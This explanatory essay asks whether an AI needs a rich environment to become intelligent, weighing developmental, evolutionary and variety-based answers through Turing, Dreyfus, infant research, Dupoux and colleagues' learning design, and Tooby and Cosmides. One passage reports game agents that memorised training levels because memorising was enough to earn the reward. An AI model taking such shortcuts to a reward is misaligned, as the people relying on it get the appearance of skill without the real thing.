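# Does an artificial mind need a rich environment to become intelligent? The developmental view, the evolutionary reply and the evidence

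## The question and the ideas it rests on

A rich environment gives a learner much varied and structured input and, usually, the chance to act on it. Human children need such an environment to develop normally. AI researchers have argued about whether an artificial mind would also need one to become intelligent since at least 1950, when Alan Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. In *AI in &lt;what?&gt;*, Justin Corwin (2002) asked whether a developing AI should have an explicit environment to live in, and what kind would be best. He posted it on 19 May 2002 to SL4, an internet mailing list for people interested in machines smarter than humans.

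Corwin thought an AI should have an environment, for four reasons. It would train the AI to accept input. It would let the AI build mental skills by acting and observing the results. It might keep the AI's thinking close to human thinking. So much of human language refers to physical things that a mind with only data ports and internet access could have trouble relating to people. Finally, an AI that had practised in an environment would cope better with the real world than one that had to extrapolate everything.

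Corwin also acknowledged that senses, and the machinery to interpret their input, make an AI harder to design, and that a complicated module can make a project fail. But he worried more that the code would run correctly and no mind would develop because the environment was too sparse. He settled on a virtual world slightly less detailed than the real one.

He admitted that his evidence was slight. He pointed to memory palaces, in which people remember facts by placing them in imagined rooms, and to generals who reportedly could not think about strategy while sitting down. He also imagined a child with eyesight twice as sharp as normal. The child's visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, would get more practice, and the child would learn to sort what it saw by finer differences of shade and shape. That habit might then spread to other kinds of thinking.

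Corwin changed the child's sense organ but not the child's surroundings, so the story bears more on richer senses than on richer environments. (The list had not settled its vocabulary. Two weeks earlier, in *Re: DGI Paper*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) had explained that he was trying to keep the word "sensory" for information from sense organs, because a mind's own imagery passes through the same working memory but has another source.) The child also comes with a visual cortex ready to use the extra detail. A computer program has nothing like that unless somebody builds or trains it, and Corwin wanted to know what rich input would do for a learner without that equipment.

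### Evolution and learning in animals

Two processes fit an animal to its surroundings at very different speeds. Natural selection works across generations. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, give an example in *Evolutionary Psychology* (1993). An ancestral human whose brain circuits made dung smell sweet would have caught more diseases, found less food and fewer mates, and left fewer children than a neighbour who found it disgusting. Children tend to inherit their parents' circuits, so the circuits that made dung smell sweet became rarer until none remained.

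An adaptation is a reliably developing feature of an organism that natural selection built because it solved a recurring problem. The problem must also have affected, directly or indirectly, how many offspring the organism's ancestors left. Disgust at dung is an example. People can also do mathematics and drive cars, which no hunter-gatherer had to do. Cosmides and Tooby treat such abilities as by-products of circuits that selection built for other purposes.

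Learning happens within one lifetime. Fandakova and Hartley (2020), in *Mechanisms of learning and plasticity in childhood and adolescence*, describe it as acquiring and updating skills and knowledge through experience. Learning comes with lasting changes in the brain, in which connections between nerve cells form, disappear, strengthen or weaken.

Neuroscientists distinguish two ways that experience shapes the brain, a distinction that *On Neuroeducation* credits to Greenough and colleagues in 1987. Experience-expectant development relies on input that nearly every member of the species receives, such as patterned light. Experience-dependent development stores what a particular individual encounters, which amounts to ordinary learning. *Use it and/or lose it*, a review of recovery after stroke, reports that the two share some cellular machinery, but that experience-expectant change lays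 down the brain's main wiring and experience-dependent change refines it throughout life.

### How artificial learners learn

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple units arranged in layers and loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection between units has a weight, which sets how much one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The network learns which features to detect through this process, rather than having them written in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model, in which early layers may come to detect edges and later ones faces, because those patterns helped to reduce error.

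Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers give the network billions or trillions of examples, often text from across the internet, and usually train it to predict missing parts or what comes next. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which rewarded actions become more likely. The reward may come from people's judgements of the model's answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answers are right.

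A learner that acts needs an environment to act in, usually a simulation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard formal model. At every step the environment is in some state, which the learner may see only in part. The learner chooses an action. A rule then sets the probability of each possible next state, and the learner receives a new observation and a numerical reward. Training aims to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the successive rewards and γ, a number of at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

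Programmers can write the simulation's rule in code or train a second neural network to predict what would happen next. Either kind of simulation is cheaper and safer than reality, and developers can repeat it. An AI that learned to drive by trial and error on public roads would have many accidents before it drove well.

Li and colleagues stress that such an environment lets a model learn from the consequences of its own output. A model that learns from fixed data gets no such feedback, so a small early error can grow uncorrected. In an interactive environment, the error changes what comes next, and the model can learn to recover. Their survey also starts from the premise that models need interaction with the world to reach human-level skill, but this contrast doesn't establish so strong a claim. "Training environment" can also mean any tasks, data or simulated world from which an artificial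 learner gets its feedback, and in that sense even a model trained on text has one.

### What an environment does for a learner

Corwin used the word "environment" for things that play quite different roles in development. One role is to trigger development that the learner is already prepared for. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) gives two examples. The temperature at which an alligator egg incubates determines the animal's sex, and royal jelly turns a honeybee larva into a queen. Neither warmth nor royal jelly has a comparable effect on a human baby. The alligator egg already contains the instructions for building a male or a female, and temperature selects between them.

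If an AI needed a rich environment in this sense, it would need a particular ingredient rather than general richness, just as an alligator egg gains nothing from a more varied nest. It would also need an existing programme for that ingredient to trigger. Some cases in brain development are less clear-cut. The wiring of the visual cortex depends on competition between signals from the two eyes. If one eye gets no stimulation early in life, the other takes over much of its territory in the cortex, and this is hard to reverse. Here the input helps form the wiring, though the brain already has a place for that input.

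Environments also supply information. A child in Lisbon learns that a dog is a *cão* because the people around her use that word, which her genes could not have supplied. Tooby and Cosmides describe other people's minds and the local language as stores of information that a child's development draws on. Pretraining similarly supplies information to a neural network. In this sense, needing a rich environment means needing enough information about whatever the learner will have to deal with, and that information can come through any channel that carries it. A library might be a very rich environment by this measure, though an infant could not use it.

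The remaining role is to reward general skill over narrow skill. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built sixteen simple video games whose levels a program generates at random, so the supply never runs out. They trained game-playing agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, then tested them on new ones. Agents trained on small sets did well on the training levels but badly on the new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

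In another test, the agents always met the levels in the same order and became competent at the first several. But when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Training had taught the agents to memorise because memorising was enough to earn the reward.

These games are not rich in the ordinary sense, since the agent sees a picture only 64 pixels square and has fifteen actions. The variety of the games was what mattered, and variety also helps language models that see no picture at all. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained four small models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds of problem, such as sorting numbers or filling in a Sudoku grid, and tested them on 50 unseen kinds. Larger collections gave better results for every model. A single kind of problem can generate unlimited examples, so the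 gain did not come from the number of examples. The 50 test kinds came from the same hand-made suite as the training kinds, so they were less new to the models than "unseen" suggests.

Too little variety can even do harm. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in one domain greatly improved language-model agents in that domain but often made them worse in others. If this is why an AI needs a rich environment, the environment must have enough kinds of task that no shortcut works on all of them, but the tasks themselves can be drab.

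Separating these roles shows how Corwin's reasons differ. His hope that the AI would not have to extrapolate everything is about information. Building skills by action and response is mostly about rewarding general skill. Training the AI to accept input might be about triggering or information, depending on how the AI is made. His wish to keep the AI close to people describes the kind of mind he wanted to end up with and doesn't fit any of these roles.

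### What the learner is supposed to become

Corwin expected his virtual world to produce the most "useful, relatable, and intelligent" AI. Those qualities can come apart.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defined intelligence in 1993 as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. *Intelligence, Mind* explains that, other things equal, a system is therefore more intelligent the more complex the goals it can achieve and the environments in which it can achieve them. The definition refers only to the environment where the system performs, and leaves open where it learned.

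A human-like mind has roughly human strengths, weaknesses and ways of seeing things, but a system can be very useful without having one. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* called the abilities of leading AI systems "jagged" because they excelled on difficult tests but failed at some basic tasks, a combination nobody would expect in a person with a science degree. Even so, almost a billion people were using these systems.

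Then there is kind character, which many parents would put first. Developers produce something close to it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that fit people's preferences. This shapes conduct, but whether it also produces character is a separate question. Someone could believe that a mind needs an affectionate upbringing to become kind but no upbringing at all to become intelligent, and evidence for one claim would not support the other. Most of the argument about rich environments concerns useful intelligence, but an appeal to childhood can easily shift the subject to the other two.

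There are three main answers to Corwin on useful intelligence. The developmental answer is that a mind needs something like a human childhood, with senses, company and play, before it can become generally intelligent. The evolutionary answer is that children need these things because humans evolved to need them, so their need tells us little about other minds. This answer draws on Tooby and Cosmides's argument that an organism's evolved design determines how its surroundings can affect it. The third answer is that a learner needs varied experience to become generally capable, but the experience need not resemble a childhood.

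*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes a recent case for varied experience. It treats competence across environments with different rules as a defining feature of general intelligence, and argues that language agents' performance often collapses when the rules change because developers train them in a narrow set of fixed environments. The argument rests partly on the human example, attributing people's adaptability to the endless supply of new physical and digital worlds they can explore. A defender of the evolutionary answer would ask how much of that adaptability is innate.

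## The case that a mind must grow up acting in a rich world

The developmental answer starts from the fact that every intelligent adult human was once a baby. Lungarella and Gomez, writing about robots that develop, argue that because evolution produced some of the highest known forms of intelligence through development, it is "plausible to assume" that development is crucial for intelligent machines as well. The obvious gap in this inference is that evolution could not produce adults directly, because an animal starts as a single cell, whereas an engineer can copy a finished program in seconds. Most defenders of the developmental answer therefore also argue, for quite different reasons, that growing up in a rich world would do something for a machine that its makers couldn't do more simply.

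### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. He estimated that sixty people writing the program by hand might need fifty years, even if they threw nothing away. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programming the state at birth and then teaching the machine might be much less work than programming the adult. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because that would be easy to program.

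Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would try to teach it, change the design and see whether the next machine learned better. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it.

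Turing thought it mattered little that the machine would have no legs and might have no eyes. The example of Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, convinced him that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other". Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, draws a different lesson from her life. Keller still had touch, hunger, pain and a sense of her own movements, and she had a human brain, including a visual cortex that she could use for other kinds of thinking. Her education shows that a human being can learn without sight or hearing, but a machine might lack much more than those two senses.

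Turing insisted that the teacher give the pupil instructions in some language as well as rewards and punishments, because each reward or punishment conveys at most one yes-or-no answer. Spelling out a poem of a thousand letters with these alone would take nearly five thousand of them. Turing's child machine therefore needs its environment to supply information, and a text connection to a patient teacher might be rich enough.

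Turing had considered bodies more closely two years earlier, in a 1948 report that the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*. Turing imagined replacing the parts of a man with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands, all controlled by a remote computer. He called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, although the machine would still have no experience of food, sex or sport. But he thought the robot would take too long to build, so he recommended seeing what a brain with little or no body could do in games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. By 1950 he was undecided between starting with chess and buying the machine the best sense organs available, then teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them, and he wanted researchers to try both.

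### Bodies and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much stronger claim in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He suspected that detached, logical thinking derives from "lower" abilities that people exercise with their bodies. His main example was pattern recognition. How a feature looks depends on what people take the whole to be, so they don't recognise things by ticking off features. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Someone who expects water but gets milk tastes neither at first. Dreyfus thought that such anticipations of the whole depend on having a body that can move and handle things, and that a computer could not have them because it must build wholes out of separately defined parts.

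He applied this to speech. Listeners hear the same sound wave as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect, so he thought further progress towards a machine that types what people say was unlikely. Phones now do this routinely. They use neural networks that learn from recordings, which are not the rule-following programs Dreyfus had in mind. But the networks have no bodies either, and he had written that this kind of processing was possible only for embodied beings. (He had critics from the start. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of an argument that no computer-controlled arm could be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.)

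Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, later asked how a program with millions of stored facts could pick out the ones relevant at a given moment. People betting on a horse usually consider its age, jockey and past results, but they would also see that a fight between the jockey and the owner mattered. Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, along with the facts that normally matter in them. Dreyfus replied that the program would need another description to identify which situation it was in, another to identify when to use that one, and so on without end.

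Dreyfus thinks people avoid this regress because practice changes how they see things. A teacher in a familiar classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners, but when the room gets too warm, the windows stand out as things to open. Feedback from the environment has trained the teacher's sense of what matters. This is close to rewarding general skill, one of the roles an environment can play, but it works only on a learner that cares what happens to it, such as one that dislikes being hot. Dreyfus concludes that an AI would need "a model of a body very much like ours", with human needs, pleasures and pains, and he thinks nobody will ever build one.

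The conclusion is reasonable for a machine meant to find things significant in the way people do, but much weaker for a machine with another purpose. A program that bets on horses loses money when it ignores a fight between the jockey and the owner. It needs race results and gossip from the stables to learn from, but it doesn't need to feel hunger. Dreyfus is right that nobody could list every relevant fact beforehand, but a learner that gets feedback can manage without the list.

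Brooks took a more practical view of bodies. In the 1980s he built simple mobile robots at MIT on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". A robot that relies on its sensors instead of a stored description has nothing to correct when somebody moves a chair. Brooks also held that perceiving and moving about are a necessary basis for higher intellect, so researchers should begin with something like an insect. These robots get information from their environment as they act, but they need not have grown up in it, and Dreyfus complains that Brooks left learning to future research.

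Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then moved from insect-like robots to the much more ambitious Cog, a humanoid robot that was meant to speak and to handle objects guided by its eyes. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals. Dennett told him that progress was just slower than expected because the project lacked graduate students. Brooks was more troubled, and wondered in print whether researchers were missing something basic about how living systems work.

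### What babies learn by acting

Research on infants offers more direct evidence about growing up. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), the psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser argue that starting as a baby in a physical, social and linguistic world is crucial to the flexibility and inventiveness of human intelligence. They offer six lessons for building an intelligent agent. It should have several senses, develop in steps, live in a physical world, explore, spend time with more mature partners and learn a language.

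Smith and Gasser support the first lesson with a study of transparent boxes. Nine-month-old babies are worse at getting a toy out of a transparent box with an opening on one side than out of an opaque one, because they reach straight for the toy and hit the wall of the box. Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave eight-month-olds either transparent or opaque buckets, and asked parents only to leave the buckets in the toy box. A month later, the babies with transparent buckets quickly found the opening in a transparent box, while the others still failed. Smith and Gasser explain that the first group had learned through touch what a solid transparent surface looks like, without any teacher.

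The second lesson rests partly on a hiding game. Babies of eight to ten months who have repeatedly found a toy under lid A keep reaching for A, even after they watch someone hide the toy under lid B. They stop making this mistake at about the time they start to crawl. When researchers put younger babies in wheeled walkers, which let them move on their own three or four months early, the babies also improved at the hiding game earlier. Moving past, around and into things apparently changes how a baby keeps track of where objects are.

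Both studies give fairly strong evidence because the researchers changed the babies' experience instead of waiting for them to grow. But the bucket study also shows that the benefit can depend on a specific piece of information in the environment. Both groups had new buckets to play with, and only the babies with transparent ones learned about transparency. A box full of other toys might not have helped at all.

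Smith and Gasser also think the order of experiences matters. They cite kittens whose eyes researchers opened too early, and neural networks that sometimes learn a task only when the easy examples come first. Some critics say that helping a network in this way is cheating.

The boldest of the lessons concerns exploration. In a study of four babies learning to reach, some flailed and had to calm their arms, while others sat placidly and had to learn to lift them. All four arrived at much the same way of reaching by repeating movements that had happened to touch a toy. Smith and Gasser conclude that a system that connects its senses by their timing "only needs to be set in motion" to discover both tasks and solutions. However, the sight of the toy excited the babies before they knew how to reach, and a robot has no such interest unless somebody builds it in or trains it.

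Parents and language then add information in a form that suits the learner. For example, one parent pulling out a toy tape measure stretched the word "pull" for as long as the tape was moving. Children learn their first words slowly, but at about 18 to 20 months most begin to learn four to nine new words a day. Smith and Gasser's explanation is that children learn from many cases, such as round balls and cup-shaped cups, that solid objects with the same name generally have the same shape. They can then learn a new name from one example. Experimenters have sped up children's word learning by teaching them this regularity.

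### Learning by watching, acting and switching between them

A toddler with a new toy may poke it at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or stop and imagine what the toy could do. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik contrast this with AI models, whose engineers choose the data, set the order of training and normally end it before release. They propose a three-part design for machines that would make these decisions themselves.

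System A learns by observation. Let x be an example, such as a sentence, from a source of data D. A task generator G splits x into an input xᵢₙ, perhaps the sentence with one word missing, and a target xₜₐᵣ, the missing word. A network f with adjustable weights θ computes an answer from the input, and a loss L measures how far the answer is from the target. Training looks for the best weights, θ*:

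θ* = arg min over θ of E[ L( f(xᵢₙ; θ), xₜₐᵣ ) ]

Here E means the average over examples from D, and "arg min" means the value of θ that makes this average smallest. Pretraining a language model fits this description, and Dupoux and colleagues say a baby's early learning of speech sounds does too. Newborns can tell apart sounds from many languages, but between six and twelve months babies get better at the sounds of their own language and worse at others.

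System A can extract abstract patterns from huge amounts of data. But people have to choose D and G for it, and it can't decide what to look at next. What it learns isn't tied to anything it can do. It also struggles to tell causes from correlations. A system that only watched barometers could learn that the needle falls before a storm, but it would have trouble finding out that pushing the needle down doesn't cause one.

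System B learns by action, as babies do when they roll and crawl before they walk. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a final step T. At step t, the system takes an action aₜ in state sₜ and earns the reward r(sₜ, aₜ). It chooses actions by its policy π, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, and it looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

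Σ sums the terms from t = 0 to T, γ again makes later rewards count for less, and E averages over randomness in the policy and the world.

Unlike System A, System B can find solutions that nobody has shown it. However, it often needs an enormous number of attempts to learn even a simple task, and somebody has to define the reward. It also struggles when there are too many possible actions. Dupoux and colleagues estimate that a robot or an animated figure can move in 200 to 300 independent ways. Even if each of 200 had only two settings, there would be more than 10⁶⁰ combinations.

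The two systems can make up for each other's weaknesses. System A can reduce sensory input to a few useful quantities and predict the results of actions, so that System B can plan instead of trying everything. System A's prediction errors can also guide System B's exploration. System B can in turn collect better data for System A, for instance by turning the head towards something puzzling or pushing an object to see whether it moves. Engineers have combined the two in game-playing programs and some robots, but people still fix in advance when each kind of learning happens.

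System M would take over that decision. It would monitor summary signals, such as uncertainty, prediction errors, low energy or the direct gaze of another creature, rather than process sights or movements itself. Based on these signals, it would open or close the connections between System A, System B and a store of memories. During something like sleep, it could shut off the senses and motors and let both systems learn from memories. Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M itself be fixed from birth. Some of its signals could be very simple, since a newborn's preference for faces amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background.

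This design is hard to start. System A needs the data that action provides, System B needs System A's summary of the world, and System M needs sensible signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues therefore propose an outer search that works like evolution. Let φ stand for an agent's "genes". They determine the agent's starting condition, and a lifetime of learning follows:

A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

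Init builds the newborn agent, with A₀ and B₀ as the initial states of its two learning systems and M as its fixed System M. Update is the learning rule, i counts the updates, and Env is the environment. After the last update, number K, the outer search scores the whole life and looks for better genes:

φ* = arg min over φ of F(A₀ … Aₖ, B₀ … Bₖ)

The function F measures failure over a life, so the best genes, φ*, minimize F. People would design only F and the environments. The search would replace Turing's experimenter, but it could not diagnose why a particular child machine was failing.

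A whole simulated life gives the outer search only one data point, so the search might need millions of lives, each with millions of data points of its own, for a total of at least trillions. The simulated worlds would have to run faster than real time and still be realistic and varied enough to train all three systems.

In this design, the environment plays all the roles that Corwin treated as one. It informs System A, rewards general skill in System B and in the outer search, and triggers built-in responses in System M. But Dupoux and colleagues also accept much of the evolutionary answer. They point out that no animal starts with a randomly connected brain, and their agent can benefit from a rich childhood only because earlier generations have already equipped it to do so.

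They also aim for something narrower than intelligence, namely machines that keep learning on their own after release. A model could be very useful without that ability. They call their design a blueprint and report no test of the whole design. They say engineers need not reproduce the full complexity of living things even to build such machines, and they guess that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are decades away.

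### The trouble with robot childhoods

Researchers in developmental robotics have tried to raise robots somewhat as parents raise children. Stefik and Price (2023) defend this approach in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*. An AI would begin with some innate competences, which evolution-like search or human programmers could supply, and use each new competence to acquire the next. They illustrate the goal with a toddler who sees his father standing at a closet door with his arms full of presents, and gets up to open it. The toddler has to grasp what his father wants, why the plan is about to fail and how to help. Stefik and Price compare language models to pedantic children with book knowledge and no real experience.

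They admit that developmental robotics has yet to build an AI with the dependable abilities of an adult. Most projects ended short of what they call the Toddler Barrier, which corresponds to a child of about two, just before speech becomes fluent. The robots also fail to cross a Reading Barrier, beyond which they could learn from written sources and judge which ones to trust. Turing expected his machine to get much of its education through language, so a robot that never reaches fluent speech misses most of the education he had in mind.

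Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, thinks the emphasis on bodies has held robotics back. In *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* (2009), he grants that a robot that perceives and acts in the world must have a body, since that is true by definition. But he rejects the further claims that intelligence requires a particular type of body, that all thinking is about sensing and moving, and that it all takes place in mechanisms closely coupled to sensors and motors. Someone proving a theorem about prime numbers, for example, isn't thinking about sensing or moving. He also complains that working with physical robots forces researchers to solve too many problems at once, so they neglect other questions, such as what abstract features of its surroundings an animal or robot has to learn about. Sloman (2006) suggests that even animals without language may think with internal symbols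 that have a kind of grammar, and that a robot may need such symbols before it can talk.

The best reply is that childhood makes the problems manageable by spreading them out. Aberystwyth University's *Why AI can't ever reach its full potential without a physical body* (2020) points out that infants face the same difficulties as robots but don't solve them all at once. Newborns have blurry vision and their muscles tend to move together, so they have less to take in and fewer movements to control. Researchers could also avoid broken motors by simulating the body. Stefik and Price, following Smith, say that science has had great success by taking things apart but still can't explain how simple parts combine into an agent that runs its own life. If seeing, moving and talking help to build one another, a researcher who studies each in isolation may never find out how.

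This reply works better against the complaint about engineering than against the rest of the criticism. It does not show that all thinking is about sensing and moving. Developmental roboticists have also already tried having their robots learn in stages, and the robots did not reach the level of a toddler.

### Helpful or indispensable

Defenders of the developmental answer easily shift between saying that a rich world would help and saying that nothing else will work. Aberystwyth University's title makes the stronger claim. The University of Sheffield's *AI unlikely to gain human-like cognition* reports a weaker one, that AI is "much more likely" to develop human-like cognition if it learns through connections to the real world, which robots can provide. Researchers can test the weaker claim by comparing similar learners with and without a particular experience, as the bucket study did.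 To establish the stronger claim, they would have to rule out every other route to the same ability. Studies of babies can't do that, because every baby has a body and an evolved brain. Dreyfus's argument about relevance is the right kind of argument for the stronger claim, since it is meant to apply to any program, but it works best against programs that don't learn from feedback.

Acting in a world may also matter more than having a body. In a reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots* argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. An agent could instead act inside an operating system or a database. Its actions would have real consequences, since a file it deletes is gone, and experiments on it would cost far less than those on a robot.

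Goertzel calls embodiment valuable but "not necessary", yet he thinks it would be foolish to build a general AI entirely without it, because people know far more than they can state. Cyc, a hand-built database of more than a million common-sense facts, distinguishes fourteen meanings of the word "in" but, in his view, still misses what it really means. The word "give" raises a similar problem. If Ben gives Izabela a ball, he no longer has it, but if he gives her a cold, he may still have it. A programmer could add a rule for solid objects, then exceptions to that rule, and never finish. A mind that had watched and taken part in many cases of giving could learn the pattern for itself.

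Goertzel wants the environment mainly as a source of information, though he also thinks steering a body is good practice for planning and self-understanding. He would put a "baby mind" into a simulated world and talk with it about what it sees and does there. He would also give it as many prepared facts as possible, preferably in simple English, so that it would not have to learn everything through experience. His group began connecting its system, Novamente, to a simulated world in May 2004.

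Goertzel also considered whether an AI could get its common sense from words alone. He expected teaching by conversation to be "very, very painfully slow". He agreed that the internet already contained the knowledge implicitly, but he thought a program would need common sense to understand ordinary text and would have to understand the text to get common sense from it. He hoped to break this circle with facts that people wrote out in simple sentences. Language models are pretrained on ordinary internet text, without those simple sentences or a simulated body, so they directly test his reasoning.

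## Tooby and Cosmides on why evolved design decides what an environment does

A child and a houseplant can spend a year in the same nursery, with the same toys, company and conversation, and only the child will learn anything. The evolutionary answer starts from this difference between the child and the plant, whereas defenders of the developmental answer mostly describe what the nursery supplies. The main source for the evolutionary answer is *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides's chapter in *The Adapted Mind* (1992). The chapter is about people and other animals and aims to reform the social sciences, but Yudkowsky later applied its reasoning to AI.

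### The view they attacked

Tooby and Cosmides thought that one view had guided psychology and the social sciences for about a century. They called it the Standard Social Science Model. It holds that the mind is a general-purpose learner that culture fills. The argument is that babies are much the same everywhere, but adults in different places speak, believe and behave very differently. A constant can't explain a difference, so human nature can't explain how adults' minds are organised. Babies also lack nearly all the abilities of adults, so they must get them from the people around them, who already have them. Culture therefore makes the individual and is itself the product of earlier culture. Human nature contributes only an ability to learn, which must work equally well on whatever a culture happens to contain. Tooby and Cosmides call such a learning or reasoning procedure content-independent,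 because it treats every subject alike and starts with no knowledge of any.

Tooby and Cosmides quote Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, who called individual natures "merely the indeterminate material that the social factor molds and transforms". The anthropologist Clifford Geertz compared the mind to a computer that gets its programs from culture. In *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, Tooby and Cosmides (2015) liken the mind, on this view, to a video camera, which adds nothing of its own to what it records. Turing's hope that a child's brain is like a new notebook is similar.

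Tooby and Cosmides describe the model as its opponents, and they admit that they simplify the work of hundreds of scholars. Geertz had said that nobody serious believed in a blank slate, but they reply that he had only replaced the blank slate with blank procedures. They agree with the model that babies everywhere have the same basic design and that children take in a great deal of information from other people.

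Tooby and Cosmides argue that an ability can need a particular environment to develop without being produced by it. Many arguments for a rich environment conclude that company and conversation produce a child's abilities, because the abilities fail to develop without them. Geertz, for example, thought that people who grew up without culture would be "mental basket cases". Tooby and Cosmides accept that a child who survives years of isolation may never learn to speak. In their view, she had the same equipment for learning a language as everybody else but never received the input it needed, just as a car with a complete engine doesn't move without petrol.

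They also object to assuming that anything missing at birth must be learned later. Children are born without teeth and grow them without being taught. Mental equipment could mature on a schedule in the same way. This is a problem for Turing's plan to program a child's mind, which he assumed would be simple. Someone who copied only the abilities a newborn displays might leave out equipment that develops years later.

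### How selection picks out an environment

Every trait of an organism depends on both its genes and its surroundings, and a change in either can change the result. Tooby and Cosmides apply this to everything from the subtlest touch in Richard Strauss's last performance of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony to the calcium salts in his bones at birth. They conclude that nobody can sort traits into genetic and environmental ones, or rank them by how genetic they are, just as nobody can say how much of a phone call is due to each of the two phones. (Researchers can still ask how far differences between people go with differences in their genes. Tooby and Cosmides treat that as a separate question.)

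Tooby and Cosmides distinguish two meanings of "environment". One is the total state of the universe, which no animal's genes brought about. The other is the "developmentally relevant environment", the parts of the world that an organism's evolved design allows to affect its development. They think many social scientists confuse the two. These social scientists would argue that only the genes evolved, while geology, weather and history produced the surroundings, so the environment must dilute whatever evolution contributes.

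Some notation, which the chapter doesn't use, makes the difference clearer. Let e be the state of an organism's surroundings and D its developmental design, a rule that gives an outcome, D(e), for each e the organism might meet. For an alligator egg, D gives a male at some temperatures and a female at others, while for a human embryo it gives the same sex at both. The same temperatures have different effects because the rules differ. For the same reason, royal jelly changes how a honeybee larva develops but not how a baby does.

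Many bats navigate by echoes that people cannot hear. The relevant environment can differ even between two mechanisms in the same animal. Rats use their elaborate sense of smell to choose food, but according to Tooby and Cosmides, the mechanisms that rats use to find their way ignore smells and rely on the geometry of the place.

Because the rule makes the connection, it could in principle connect almost anything to anything. Tooby and Cosmides imagine genetic engineers who build honeybee larvae that develop into workers if, and only if, they hear recitations of Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". The poem would be as important to these bees as royal jelly is to real ones. Someone who studied only the poem, however carefully, would never discover this effect, because nothing in the poem itself explains it.

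Suppose that some members of a species have design D₁, which ignores temperature, and others have D₂, which responds to it. If the animals with D₂ leave more offspring, D₂ spreads until every member of the species has it. Temperature has then become part of the species' developmentally relevant environment, although the weather itself has not changed. Each time selection favours one gene over another, it also favours one rule over another, and the rule determines which things in the world matter to development. This is what Tooby and Cosmides mean when they say that the environment is as much a product of evolution as the genes are.

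Tooby and Cosmides make an exception for physical necessity, since a falling rock injures a baby whatever her design. They claim that evolved design decides "what organized consequences the environment can have", and an injury isn't organised in this sense. The claim also needs care when applied to things that no distant ancestor met. A child who learns to read responds to print in a highly organised way, but writing is too recent for selection to have prepared her for it. Tooby and Cosmides can call reading a by-product, as they do mathematics and driving. Even so, a child's development must be able to benefit from more things than selection tuned it to use.

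### The pool table with one steady cushion

Genes pass almost unchanged from parent to child while the world keeps changing, so one could object that a design that relied on the world would produce chaos. Tooby and Cosmides answer this objection with a thought experiment.

In this thought experiment, pool players face the same shot in every generation. Three of the table's four cushions wobble constantly and unpredictably, while the fourth is steady. The genes determine the direction of the cue ball. The environment is the angle of the cushion when the ball strikes it, which determines where the ball goes next. Whether the shot sinks the target ball depends on both the direction and the cushion angle. The direction varies somewhat from player to player, and those who sink the ball pass on their genes.

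At first, the balls go in all directions. A ball that hits a wobbling cushion sometimes sinks the target by luck, but the same direction will probably fail in the next generation. A ball that hits the right spot on the steady cushion succeeds every time. As an invented example, suppose the right direction always works, every other direction works one time in ten, and each success leaves the same number of copies. If 1 player in 100 begins with the right direction, the ratio of right to wrong starts at 1 to 99 and becomes 10 to 99 after one generation, 100 to 99 after two and 1,000 to 99 after three. The share of players with the right direction has then risen from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent without any player aiming.

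Tooby and Cosmides argue from the history of the game that the bounce off the cushion is part of how the shot works. Selection kept the directions that made use of the steady cushion, and without it the ball would never reach the pocket. A visitor who saw only the current game might instead describe each shot as a mixture, in which the player's genes send the ball off and a cushion that was there before the player interferes by sending it somewhere else.

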